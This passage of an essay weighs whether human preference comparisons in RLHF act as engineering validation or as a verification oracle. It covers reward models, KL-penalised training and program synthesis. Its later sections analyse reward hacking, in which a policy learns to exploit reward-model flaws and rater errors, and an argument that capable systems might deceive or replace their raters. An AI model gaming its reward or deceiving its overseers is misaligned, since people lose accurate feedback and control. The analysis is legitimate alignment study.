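# Is human preference feedback in RLHF validation or another verification oracle?

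## Verification, validation and training on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments. A developer pays or asks people, called raters, to compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer fits a second neural network, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that score well on it. Developers do this because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. Choosing between two answers is also much easier than writing a good one. Lambert (2025) treats this as one of the method's founding intuitions in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

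Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product serves its purpose for the people who will use it. RLHF does not clearly fit either category. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, which resembles validation. But every training step uses a fixed scoring function, which looks much more like verification.

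### Two questions about a product

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of lecture slides, prints these questions beside Boehm's formal definitions, which do not quite match them. Formally, verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfill the requirements from the previous phase, and validation evaluates whether the finished software complies with its requirements. The questions are the better guide, because software that meets every requirement passes both formal definitions even if the requirements were foolish.

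A sample requirement in the same slides shows why: "The train doors shall open when the train is stopped." Its success criterion is a ground speed of zero. A controller that opens the doors whenever the speed reaches zero meets this requirement, but it also opens them when the train halts at a red signal in a tunnel. No test against the requirement will catch this problem, because the error is in the requirement itself.

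NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's Systems Engineering Handbook, makes the same distinction as Boehm's questions. Verification proves that the product complies with each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, and it refers back to the concept of operations, a separate document that describes how people will use the system. Engineers can use test, analysis, inspection and demonstration for both, so the method does not distinguish them. Neither does human involvement, since an inspector who measures a bolt against a drawing is verifying. The distinction depends on what the engineer compares the product with and what can happen when the product fails the comparison.

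NASA's *Product Validation*, a later section of the handbook, goes through the process in detail. Four tests of validation come out of it:

1. Stakeholder expectations. Engineers judge the product against what customers, users and other interested parties expect of it, and not only against "shall" statements. NASA writes these expectations down too, as needs, goals and operating scenarios, so the contrast is not between written and unwritten standards.
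2. Intended environment. The product has to work where people will actually use it, or under a realistic imitation of those conditions. To find out whether a pilot can read the controls in low light, for instance, engineers can have a pilot perform flight tasks in a dim cockpit mock-up.
3. Anticipated users. The people who will operate the system do the validating "whenever possible". Where others stand in for them, the stand-ins should match them in skills, knowledge and training.
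4. Power to stop and revise. When a discrepancy appears, validation stops. If the fault lies in the test setup, engineers correct the setup and repeat the test. If it lies in the product, they talk to the customer, and the outcome may be a new design or new requirements.

Validation can use mock-ups and simulations, and NASA recommends doing it as early and as often as possible because late corrections cost more. Collecting rater comparisons on an unfinished model therefore does not by itself disqualify them as validation. Of the four tests, the power to revise the requirement is the easiest to overlook. When a product fails verification, developers repair it to meet the existing requirement, but a validation failure can lead them to change the requirement itself and, according to the handbook, sometimes ends the whole project.

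Machine learning uses "validation" in a different sense. A "validation set" is data that developers keep out of the fitting process to check how well a model does on examples it was not fitted to. Developers can hold back some comparisons in this way and measure how often the reward model predicts the raters' choices. A high score shows that the reward model agrees with existing labels, but not that those labels capture what anyone needed. In engineering terms, this check is therefore closer to verification.

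### Oracles and counterexamples

Verification can guide the search for a solution as well as check a finished one. In program synthesis, for example, a computer constructs a program from a specification. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a large family of synthesis methods as an exchange between a learner and an oracle. The learner proposes programs and sends queries, and the oracle responds. The specification is the set of all correct programs, and the learner can get information about it only from the oracle. Jha and Seshia also assume that the oracle is sound, meaning that it responds correctly to every query.

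In a membership query, the learner submits one example of behavior and the oracle labels it positive or negative. In a counterexample query, the learner submits a whole program and the oracle returns a case that proves the program wrong, if it can find one. A correctness query is stronger because the oracle returns either "YES", in which case the search can end, or "NO" with a counterexample. These queries make possible counterexample-guided refinement, which the field calls counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The learner proposes a candidate, the oracle returns a case where it fails, and the learner revises it. They repeat this until the oracle finds no failure.

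Suppose someone wants a program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. Their specification requires the output to be at least x and at least y. The loop might then run like this.

| Candidate program | Checker's response |
|---|---|
| return x | fails for x = 0, y = 1: the output 0 is less than y |
| return y | fails for x = 1, y = 0: the output 0 is less than x |
| return x + y | fails for x = −1, y = 0: the output −1 is less than y |
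| return abs(x) + abs(y) | no counterexample exists |

The search ends with a program that returns the sum of the absolute values of x and y, so given 3 and 5 it returns 8. The oracle was sound, every counterexample was genuine, and the program satisfies the specification, but whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output equal x or y. Running the loop longer would not help, because its counterexamples come from the specification and cannot show what is missing from it. Fixing the mistake requires validation outside the loop, in which someone runs the program on 3 and 5, sees the 8, and changes the specification.

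In the theory, an oracle can be a person, so the use of human judges does not settle whether preference feedback is validation or another verification oracle. Jha and Seshia note that the oracle is sometimes a human user. Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, define an oracle more loosely, as a component, possibly a black box, that a solver can query in a predefined way. A person who labels examples on request, and whose labels the search takes as correct, fits both descriptions.

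RLHF is not strictly an instance of this loop, because a reward model returns a number rather than "YES" or a counterexample. Jha and Seshia contrast formal synthesis with ordinary machine learning, which tolerates noisy data and some misclassification, has no formal specification, and aims to optimize a cost function. In one respect, RLHF is closer to synthesis than to the machine learning they had in mind, because its developers build their oracle from human comparisons. In Jha and Seshia's account, the designer of a formal synthesis system builds or selects the oracle as part of the solution, while machine learning takes any oracle as a given part of the problem.

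### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have already trained on a large body of text and then, usually, on example answers to imitate. The recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT became the standard one. By Lambert's summary, it used about 10,000 examples for imitation, about 100,000 comparisons for the reward model, and about another 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

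Developers first collect prompts, such as questions, instructions and unfinished conversations. The model then generates two or more answers to each. In *Preference Data*, a chapter on how teams gather comparisons, Lambert stresses that these answers should come from the current model or a closely related one. Models differ in their phrasing and errors, so comparisons of a very different model's answers are less informative about the one in training.

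Most large developers hire raters through data vendors, and the raters follow instructions that run to many pages of priorities and corner cases. A rater sees the prompt and the answers and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie, but the developers still reduced each mark to a choice of one answer over the other before fitting the reward model. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

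Developers are also involved at this stage. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract of around $500,000 runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor narrow down what they want in the first weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches. Companies can also gather comparisons from the public by showing chatbot users two answers and recording which they pick. They use some of these choices for training and others only to evaluate one model against another.

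The third step turns choices into numbers. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 77 times in 100. The prediction would be the same if both scores were ten points higher, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore has no meaning by itself. No particular score makes an answer acceptable, and the better of two bad answers can score high.

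Fitting means adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, developers minimize the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, if the rater picks A, as predicted, the loss is about 0.26 and the scores shift a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 1.46, and the adjustment is more than three times as strong and narrows the gap. Over many raters, the adjustments balance when the predicted share equals the observed one. If three raters in four choose A, the gap settles near the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The gap therefore reflects how reliably raters chose one answer over the other, and does not directly measure how much better they thought it was. For most pairs of answers, no rater has made a choice, and the network extrapolates from similar comparisons.

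Finally, the developer trains the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution over answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment works toward the largest value of

average r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

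KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared. Without a restraint like this, training readily leads to overoptimization, the point past which a higher score no longer means a better answer.

Optimization with a small β can make a policy give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. In a toy case, the starting model gives only two answers, A and B, each half the time, with the same score gap of 1.2. The policy that maximizes the expression multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(1.2/β). With β at 1, the policy gives A 77% of the time, exactly as often as raters would choose it. With β at 0.5, it gives A 92% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 160,000 to 1, so the policy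 almost never gives B, even though 23 in 100 raters preferred it.

Developers choose the prompts and write the instructions, raters compare answers, and developers later inspect the results and decide whether to release the model. People don't judge the policy's answers during the reinforcement learning between the comparisons and the inspection. The reward model alone scores these answers, which no rater has seen and some of which are unlike anything in the comparisons. Developers can collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and refit the reward model, a practice called iterated RLHF, but within each round the policy still learns only from the reward model's score.

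### The place of human comparisons in 2026

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, human comparisons were the main source of reward. They now share that role with AI graders and automatically checked rewards. An AI grader is a language model that takes a rater's place, either comparing answers or scoring one against a written list of criteria. Its appeal is largely its price, since Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI comparison at under a cent. Automatically checked rewards are used for tasks where a program can decide whether an answer is right, such as a math problem with a known solution or code that must pass tests. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) associates reinforcement learning after pretraining with gains in reasoning, mathematics and coding, and studies rewards of this kind. In Lambert's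 outline of the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, the main stage is large-scale training on checkable problems, and reward models for general preferences are added in a final stage that mixes the two.

Some recent methods leave human comparisons out of the reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) builds its reward from criteria specific to each prompt, an overall quality score, and checks that run as code. Three ordinary users, none of them trained annotators, compared some of the resulting answers, and the researchers treated these judgments as an "auxiliary sanity check". The human comparisons were made after training, on the finished product, where an engineer would expect to find validation.

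The largest developers still use human raters. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 says that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says that post-training aims for behavior that aligns with the values in Claude's constitution, which the company wrote. The card does not disclose how much of the training signal comes from the crowd workers. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. RLHF has become, in Lambert's phrase, "just one piece of post-training".

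The newer training signals, such as automatic checkers and AI graders, make the status of human comparisons more pressing. A program that checks a math answer is a verifier, and an AI grader with a list of criteria applies a specification that someone has written. Among the signals that train a model, human comparisons have the strongest claim to provide information from outside any specification, about what people want and whether they are getting it. The question is whether they tell developers if they are building the right product, or supply one more specification, which the reward model then enforces along with its gaps, as the checker did when it accepted 8 as the larger of 3 and 5.

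## The case that rater comparisons are validation

The case for treating rater comparisons as validation starts from people's ability to recognize good behavior that they cannot define. Even people who could not write a correct specification for a program that finds the larger of two numbers know it is wrong when it returns 8 for 3 and 5. Comparisons let people use this ability to train a model without having to define good behavior.

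### The backflip experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for tasks in which people "can only recognize the desired behavior" and may be unable to demonstrate it. One test was to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot made up of a single jointed leg. Hopper began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that came closer to a backflip. A reward model fitted to these choices supplied the reward, as in RLHF for language models. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, Hopper could flip backward, land upright and repeat the movement.

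The researchers also wrote a reward function by hand, which took them two hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the work, prints the code. In outline, it is

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Training on this formula also produced a backflip, though OpenAI found it "a lot less elegant". The formula has no term for a clean landing or a graceful movement. The person comparing clips could choose the one that had more of these qualities without having to name them.

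This is a small piece of evidence, and it doesn't show that a backflip is impossible to specify, since the hand-written formula worked. The researchers also made the comparisons themselves, then judged the backflip trained on them more elegant. Still, for this task, comparing was quicker than writing a formula and seems to have captured something the formula left out.

Elsewhere in the same study, comparisons worked much more like verification. The standard robotics tasks and Atari games already had a score, so in some runs the researchers replaced the rater with a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip. The human raters on these tasks were mostly contractors with short written guides. For Hopper's standard task, the guide told them to prefer the robot that moved farther to the right and to break near-ties by height. They were applying a stated criterion, and they usually did about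 as well as the program or slightly worse. The backflip comparisons used the same question format, but there was no score for a program to look up, and the word "backflip" was more or less the whole written requirement, so the standard came mostly from the rater.

People do not always defer to a written score, even when they can see it. In a robotics experiment from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total score displayed above it. In the kind of comparison the study illustrates, most preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. An oracle for the written reward would have chosen the higher-scoring clip.

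### Intentions without definitions

A year after the backflip experiment, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Their goal was an agent that follows its user's intentions, which the user often understands only implicitly. They proposed using feedback to learn what the user wants and reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it.

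The program assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most humans learn what others want, and neural networks already learn fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labeled examples without definitions. The program also assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question, but they expect evaluation to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert adds that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish.

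Leike and colleagues wrote that success was not guaranteed, set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, and considered only one agent with one user. They described what is learned as a specification, and treated testing and other ways of establishing trust in the trained agent as separate work. Their argument therefore supports a limited form of the validation view, in which the user's judgment adds information from outside any existing specification and the reward model turns that information into a new specification.

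Comparisons would matter less if experts could reliably write rewards themselves. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this with 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. The task was tiny. An agent moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty. To define the reward, participants had to choose just four numbers, and 53% of them submitted numbers that failed to encode the task in every layout of the grid. One participant chose these:

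| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

This looks like a sensible ranking of how pleasant each state is, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so the agent does best by drinking at the water forever, collecting 0.3 each time. In the study, 83% of participants thought in terms of how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

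A correct reward function was available, however, which gave 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Nearly all participants added further rewards to speed up learning, although their algorithms could learn without them. Evidence that experts write bad reward functions also does not show that raters supply good ones. Booth (2025) argues in an invited talk, *On Specification Data*, that experts often write erroneous specifications, and that the usual way of learning rewards from non-experts' comparisons misrepresents how people express preferences.

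### Cases nobody listed

Anyone who watched the drinking agent would soon notice that it never eats. Many specification errors are obvious once they happen but very hard to list in advance. For example, a delivery robot once stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a street crossing. No requirement covered the danger of a robot doing nothing, because nobody had thought of it.

A rater who looks at actual outputs can respond to cases that no rule covers. If a model answers someone whose dog has just died in a cheerful tone, the rater can choose a gentler reply, even if the guidelines mention neither pets nor tone. Looking at outputs can also change people's idea of what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed developers grading language model outputs and found that the grading itself led them to refine their criteria. They call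 this "criteria drift" and compare it to teachers adjusting a grading rubric as they see more students' work. A list of criteria fixed before anyone had seen the outputs would have missed these refinements.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern among domain experts and lay users, who added and refined criteria after they saw outputs. But it also raises the possibility that they were reacting to peculiarities of those outputs. Some of their earlier concerns faded during the review, perhaps because the concrete outputs narrowed their attention. A new criterion may therefore reflect what people need, or only the sample they happened to see.

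The argument also depends on raters seeing a case that exposes the error. Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues trained agents and tested their reward values before submitting them. Of these participants, 83% submitted a reward that worked when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 47% submitted one that worked when they lay in opposite corners. Judges can also miss an error in a case they do see. In OpenAI's early tests, for example, a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

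### Labels as interpretation

Raters of language models usually have written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Drawing on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that such principles rarely settle what they require in a particular case. On this account, a rater has to work out what the user is asking, decide which principles apply and settle any conflict between them before choosing an answer.

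*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a choice between "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". Helpfulness favors the aspirin, while a principle of referring people to experts favors the doctor. A rater who picks the doctor settles a question the principles left open, much as a court's ruling can settle what a vague statute means. The comparison contains information that nobody could have derived from the principles alone.

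A rater who interprets an ambiguous principle is still verifying, just as an inspector is when interpreting an ambiguous drawing. The case for validation is stronger when principles conflict or don't cover the question, because then no reading of them produces an answer and the rater has to draw on something else. That might be a sense of what the user needs, but it might also be taste or habit. Razeghi acknowledges that the data will not show which, since a single better-or-worse label doesn't record how the rater weighed the principles. Unlike a judge, the rater gives no reasons that others can review.

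### The one-bit objection

Raters' choices don't include reasons, which is part of the main objection to the validation view. When a test pilot reports that the controls are unreadable in low light, engineers learn what is wrong. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no, and less when the outcome is predictable. If raters choose answer A 77% of the time, as in the earlier example, each choice carries about 0.78 bits on average. The 900 comparisons behind the backflip hold at most 900 bits, or about 112 characters of plain text.

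A choice also leaves out how strongly the rater preferred one option, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls binary preferences "ambiguous and noisy" in practice and proposes freeform ones instead. A rater who thinks that both answers are bad, or that the model should have asked a question first, often has no way to record it. Christiano and colleagues gave their raters a "can't tell" button but left those pairs out of the data. Lambert lists written critiques and marks on particular passages as alternatives, but these are harder to collect and little used.

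The reply is that developers never rely on one comparison. If raters choose accurate answers over flattering ones on thousands of topics, the pattern reveals a standard, even if no rater ever wrote it down. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method for deriving plain-language principles from existing preference data, which people can then inspect, including for biases. With a large dataset, the lack of stated reasons is therefore a less serious problem. But a derived principle only describes the raters' choices. It does not show that they had the principle in mind or would endorse it if they read it.

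Collecting more comparisons does not reveal when both answers are bad, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Ten good answers to one prompt and ten dangerous answers to another can produce exactly the same pattern of comparisons. A rater can indicate that the prompt asks the wrong question only if one of the two answers happens to be a refusal or a request for clarification.

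Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, identifies another limit that more data cannot remove. Suppose Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find between two answers after full consideration, and β measures how much attention the rater brings to that difference. In the simplest version of Xing's model,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × Δ)

If answer A is better than answer B by 0.2 and β is 1, raters choose A 55% of the time. They also choose A 55% of the time if it is better by 4 and β is 0.05. Collecting more comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 55%, but it would not distinguish between these two cases. An almost even split may therefore mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that most raters missed.

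Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, and B is better than C. With suitable numbers, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair appears equally often, the fitted scores rank B above A because B wins more comparisons in total (B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, while A wins 60% against each).

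It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and found circular preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. By Xing's measure, they made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The effect is small and could come from pooling different voters and prompts. Xing also had to exclude the 31% of contests that ended in a tie, a judgment that a forced choice would not have recorded.

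The reply to the one-bit objection therefore works for standards that raters notice and apply often, but not for flaws that most of them overlook or judgments that the format doesn't let them express.

### Which of the four tests comparisons can pass

The case that rater comparisons are validation is strongest on stakeholder expectations, one of NASA's four tests of validation. A person who prefers the graceful backflip, or the robot movement with the lower score, is judging by what people want rather than by a stated requirement. The case weakens as raters' instructions grow longer and more detailed. Lambert describes the instructions for InstructGPT's labelers as "the spec that actually shapes the labels".

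Rater comparisons only partly meet the requirement that validation test a product in its intended environment. Raters judge actual outputs, often from the model in training, and NASA accepts realistic imitations of the conditions of use. But raters read the answers as part of their job and do not have to act on them. Razeghi adds that fixed pairs of answers cannot show how often a model would refuse or ask for clarification when generating its own response.

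Whether comparisons pass the test of anticipated users depends on who makes them. They can pass when a chatbot's own users choose between two answers, or when one user trains one agent, the case Leike and colleagues consider. Hired raters' comparisons pass only to the extent that the raters resemble the people who will use the model.

That leaves the power to stop and revise. Supporters of the validation view can argue that the reward model is RLHF's working specification, so every comparison that developers add to the data revises it. Comparisons do revise how the reward model ranks answers, but a rater cannot use them to halt a project or tell developers that their instructions are wrong. Developers have to build that power around the comparisons, as OpenAI did in at least one case. It asked members of the public to rank four possible answers to each prompt by their own preference, without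 reviewing its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It then drew up proposals from their feedback, some to clarify ambiguous wording and others to change a principle, though it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. People's rankings could change the written requirement because staff compared them with the document and considered what to rewrite, a step that fitting a reward model to the same rankings would not have included. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes a document that the company revises as it learns from deployment and feedback.

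## The case that a reward model is one more verification oracle

Raters finish their work before reinforcement learning starts. The case for calling a reward model a verification oracle concerns what happens afterwards, and it applies even if every rater judged carefully. It has four steps:

1. Once developers have fitted the reward model, it is a fixed function. The same prompt and answer always get the same score.
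2. The training algorithm queries this function with no human present. A run that samples ten answers to each of 100,000 prompts makes a million queries.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.
4. Training therefore converges on what the function scores highly, and not on what anyone meant.

The first three steps describe one round of RLHF. The fourth also assumes that the policy can produce answers that score high but aren't good. If it couldn't, converging on the function would be the same as converging on what people meant. Gans (2026) proves a version of this in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. When the reward equals true quality, training on it never makes the answers worse on average, however strong the optimization.

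Scoring by a reward model is hard to classify as anything but verification, even when the reward model is excellent. During reinforcement learning, a low score changes the policy and never the reward model, just as a failed verification changes the product and not the requirement. The argument also predicts that the policy will drift away from people's intentions, but whether that happens depends on how good the reward model is and how hard training optimizes against it.

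### Comparison queries and verification queries

A reward model is also a weaker oracle than the verifiers used in program synthesis. Those verifiers judge a whole program, refuting it with a counterexample or approving it with a certificate. A rater's comparison covers only two answers to one prompt, and it neither refutes nor approves either of them. Even a membership query, which also concerns a single example, gets an absolute label of allowed or not allowed.

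Fitting a reward model to many comparisons does not supply the missing certificate, because no score establishes that a candidate is correct and the search can stop. Jha and Seshia describe a similar difficulty in program synthesis when checking a program against its full specification is impractical, such as when working out what disguised malware does. The learner mostly uses queries for distinguishing inputs, on which two programs that both fit the examples so far behave differently. These queries rule out wrong programs quickly. Once a single program remains, the learner uses a correctness query to check it. Comparisons can narrow the field in much the same way, but standard RLHF has no correctness query at the end.

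Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Synthesis*, built a system that uses both kinds of query. Its user is a network architect who has to divide bandwidth among many flows of traffic. A verifier checks the hard constraints, for example that no link carries more than its capacity. Many designs pass, and they differ in throughput (how much traffic gets through) and latency (how long it takes). Architects find it difficult to write a formula for the trade-off. One that the researchers use as an illustration is

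value = 2 × throughput − 9 × latency − max(throughput − 350, 0) − 10 × max(latency − 28, 0)

The last two terms reduce the value of extra throughput above 350 and increase the penalty for extra latency above 28. Few people could produce these numbers on request, so the system shows the architect pairs of designs and learns from the architect's choices. Wang and colleagues regard this as a form of specification mining, which means recovering a specification that nobody has written down.

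The description fits RLHF well, and it favors the oracle view because the comparisons produce a specification. Unlike network design, though, RLHF has no hard constraints unless developers add separate checks. A network design that overloads a link fails no matter how much the architect likes it.

Ranking can even pick the wrong winner when every comparison is correct. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a language model as a collection of methods for answering, which post-training assigns to prompts. In their simplest example, the model cannot tell three prompts apart and has to use one method for all of them. Here it is with numbers filled in:

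| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on prompt 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Comparisons won, out of 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Method C is the best choice by a wide margin, but RLHF picks A because A wins more comparisons, and a narrow win counts as much as a total failure. If 0.5 is a pass, A fails a third of the time. A verifier would return prompt 3 as a counterexample for A and find none for C, so certifying would pick C, the dependable method.

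Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. For any pretrained model and any way of learning from comparisons, there is some objective on which the resulting model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of methods. This shortfall remains even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons collected during training, whereas reinforcement learning on actual values, even noisy ones, would reach the best model in the long run.

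This worst-case result shows that a bad objective exists, not that people's real preferences resemble it. In the example, the problem disappears if the model can recognize prompt 3 and switch to B. Zhao and colleagues think the result matters little for instruction following and safety training, where RLHF has done well. They expect it to matter for reasoning, where comparisons tend to penalize cautious habits such as going back over earlier steps, because these look clumsy on most problems even though they prevent a wrong answer on a few.

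### The three-answer example

An example adapted from Gans shows how a mostly accurate reward model can first improve a policy and then ruin it. The policy has three possible answers to a prompt. The third is rare and poor, but it has a feature that raises its reward without making the answer better, perhaps a long list of impressive but irrelevant references.

reward = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × feature

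| | Starting probability | Quality | Feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Answer 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Answer 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 |

At the start, the mean reward is 0.49 × 0.54 + 0.49 × 0.36 + 0.02 × 0.64, or about 0.45. The mean quality, calculated with the same weights, is about 0.74.

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Gans's λ is the β of the training objective given earlier, and a smaller λ means harder optimization. With λ at 0.1, the calculation is:

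- Answer 1: 0.49 × exp(5.4) = 0.49 × 221.4 = 108.5
- Answer 2: 0.49 × exp(3.6) = 0.49 × 36.6 = 17.9
- Answer 3: 0.02 × exp(6.4) = 0.02 × 601.8 = 12.0

Dividing each by their sum, about 138.5, gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09. When λ is 0.02, the exponents are 27, 18 and 32. Dividing everything by exp(27) first makes the arithmetic easier and leaves 0.49 × 1 = 0.49 for Answer 1, 0.49 × exp(−9) = 0.00006 for Answer 2, and 0.02 × exp(5) = 2.97 for Answer 3. These sum to about 3.46.

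| | Start | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Answer 1 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Probability of Answer 2 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Probability of Answer 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Mean reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Mean quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly moves probability from Answer 2 to Answer 1, and the reward ranks those two correctly. The odds of Answer 3 against Answer 1 are (0.02/0.49) × exp(0.10/λ), which is about 1 to 9 when λ is 0.1, 1 to 1 when λ is 0.03, and 6 to 1 when λ is 0.02.

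A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress, from 0.45 to 0.53 to 0.63. Checking the reward model before training would not have helped much. On pairs of different answers sampled from the starting model, it ranks the better answer first 92% of the time, because Answer 3 is rare until training makes it more frequent.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, so they aren't evidence of how often real reward models fail. If the feature added less than 0.3 to the reward, Answer 3 would score below Answer 1 and never gain on it. But the example supplies the premise missing from the fourth step. It is enough for the reward to overrate one reachable answer by more than that answer falls short of the best one, even if the reward is good in general.

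### Raters as a flawed oracle

So far, the error could come from how the reward model was fitted. Perhaps raters saw through the irrelevant references but the network did not learn to, in which case more comparisons that included Answer 3 would correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more pessimistic argument, that the raters themselves are at fault, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

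Yudkowsky writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Unlike random errors, these systematic ones don't average out over many comparisons. The best predictor of raters' choices therefore has to predict their mistakes too, and it gives high scores to the kinds of answers they wrongly approve. A policy that maximizes those scores is therefore pushed toward such answers. In the three-answer example, suppose the references impress the raters themselves by exactly the 0.4 in the formula. The reward model then matches their judgment perfectly, and mean quality still falls to 0.47 at λ = 0.02. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only estimate the 0.4 more precisely.

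Yudkowsky adds that nothing in training corrects a mistake of this kind. Training can fix a model's false belief about the world because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but no observation contradicts a flawed learned objective that fits all the raters' choices.

The core of this argument is sound. If raters make systematic errors and the policy can find answers that trigger them, learning the raters' judgments perfectly does not solve the problem. The size of the errors is an empirical question. The conclusion that perfectly maximizing human ratings would be fatal requires the much stronger assumption that the system is capable enough to find catastrophic ways of earning approval, such as deceiving or replacing the people who give it. In the example, moderate optimization of the same flawed reward raised quality from 0.74 to 0.82.

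If Yudkowsky's point ruled out validation by human raters, it would also rule out validation by test pilots, who make systematic errors too. Yet everyone accepts that putting a pilot in a mock-up cockpit is validation. The difference is that engineers don't normally fit a function to the pilot's verdicts and then search a million cockpit designs for the one that scores highest on it. If they did, they would probably find a cockpit that scores well because of the pilot's errors. Yudkowsky's point counts against using people's judgments as an optimization target, and much less against using them to check a product that engineers optimized for something else.

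### Direct preference optimization as a test case

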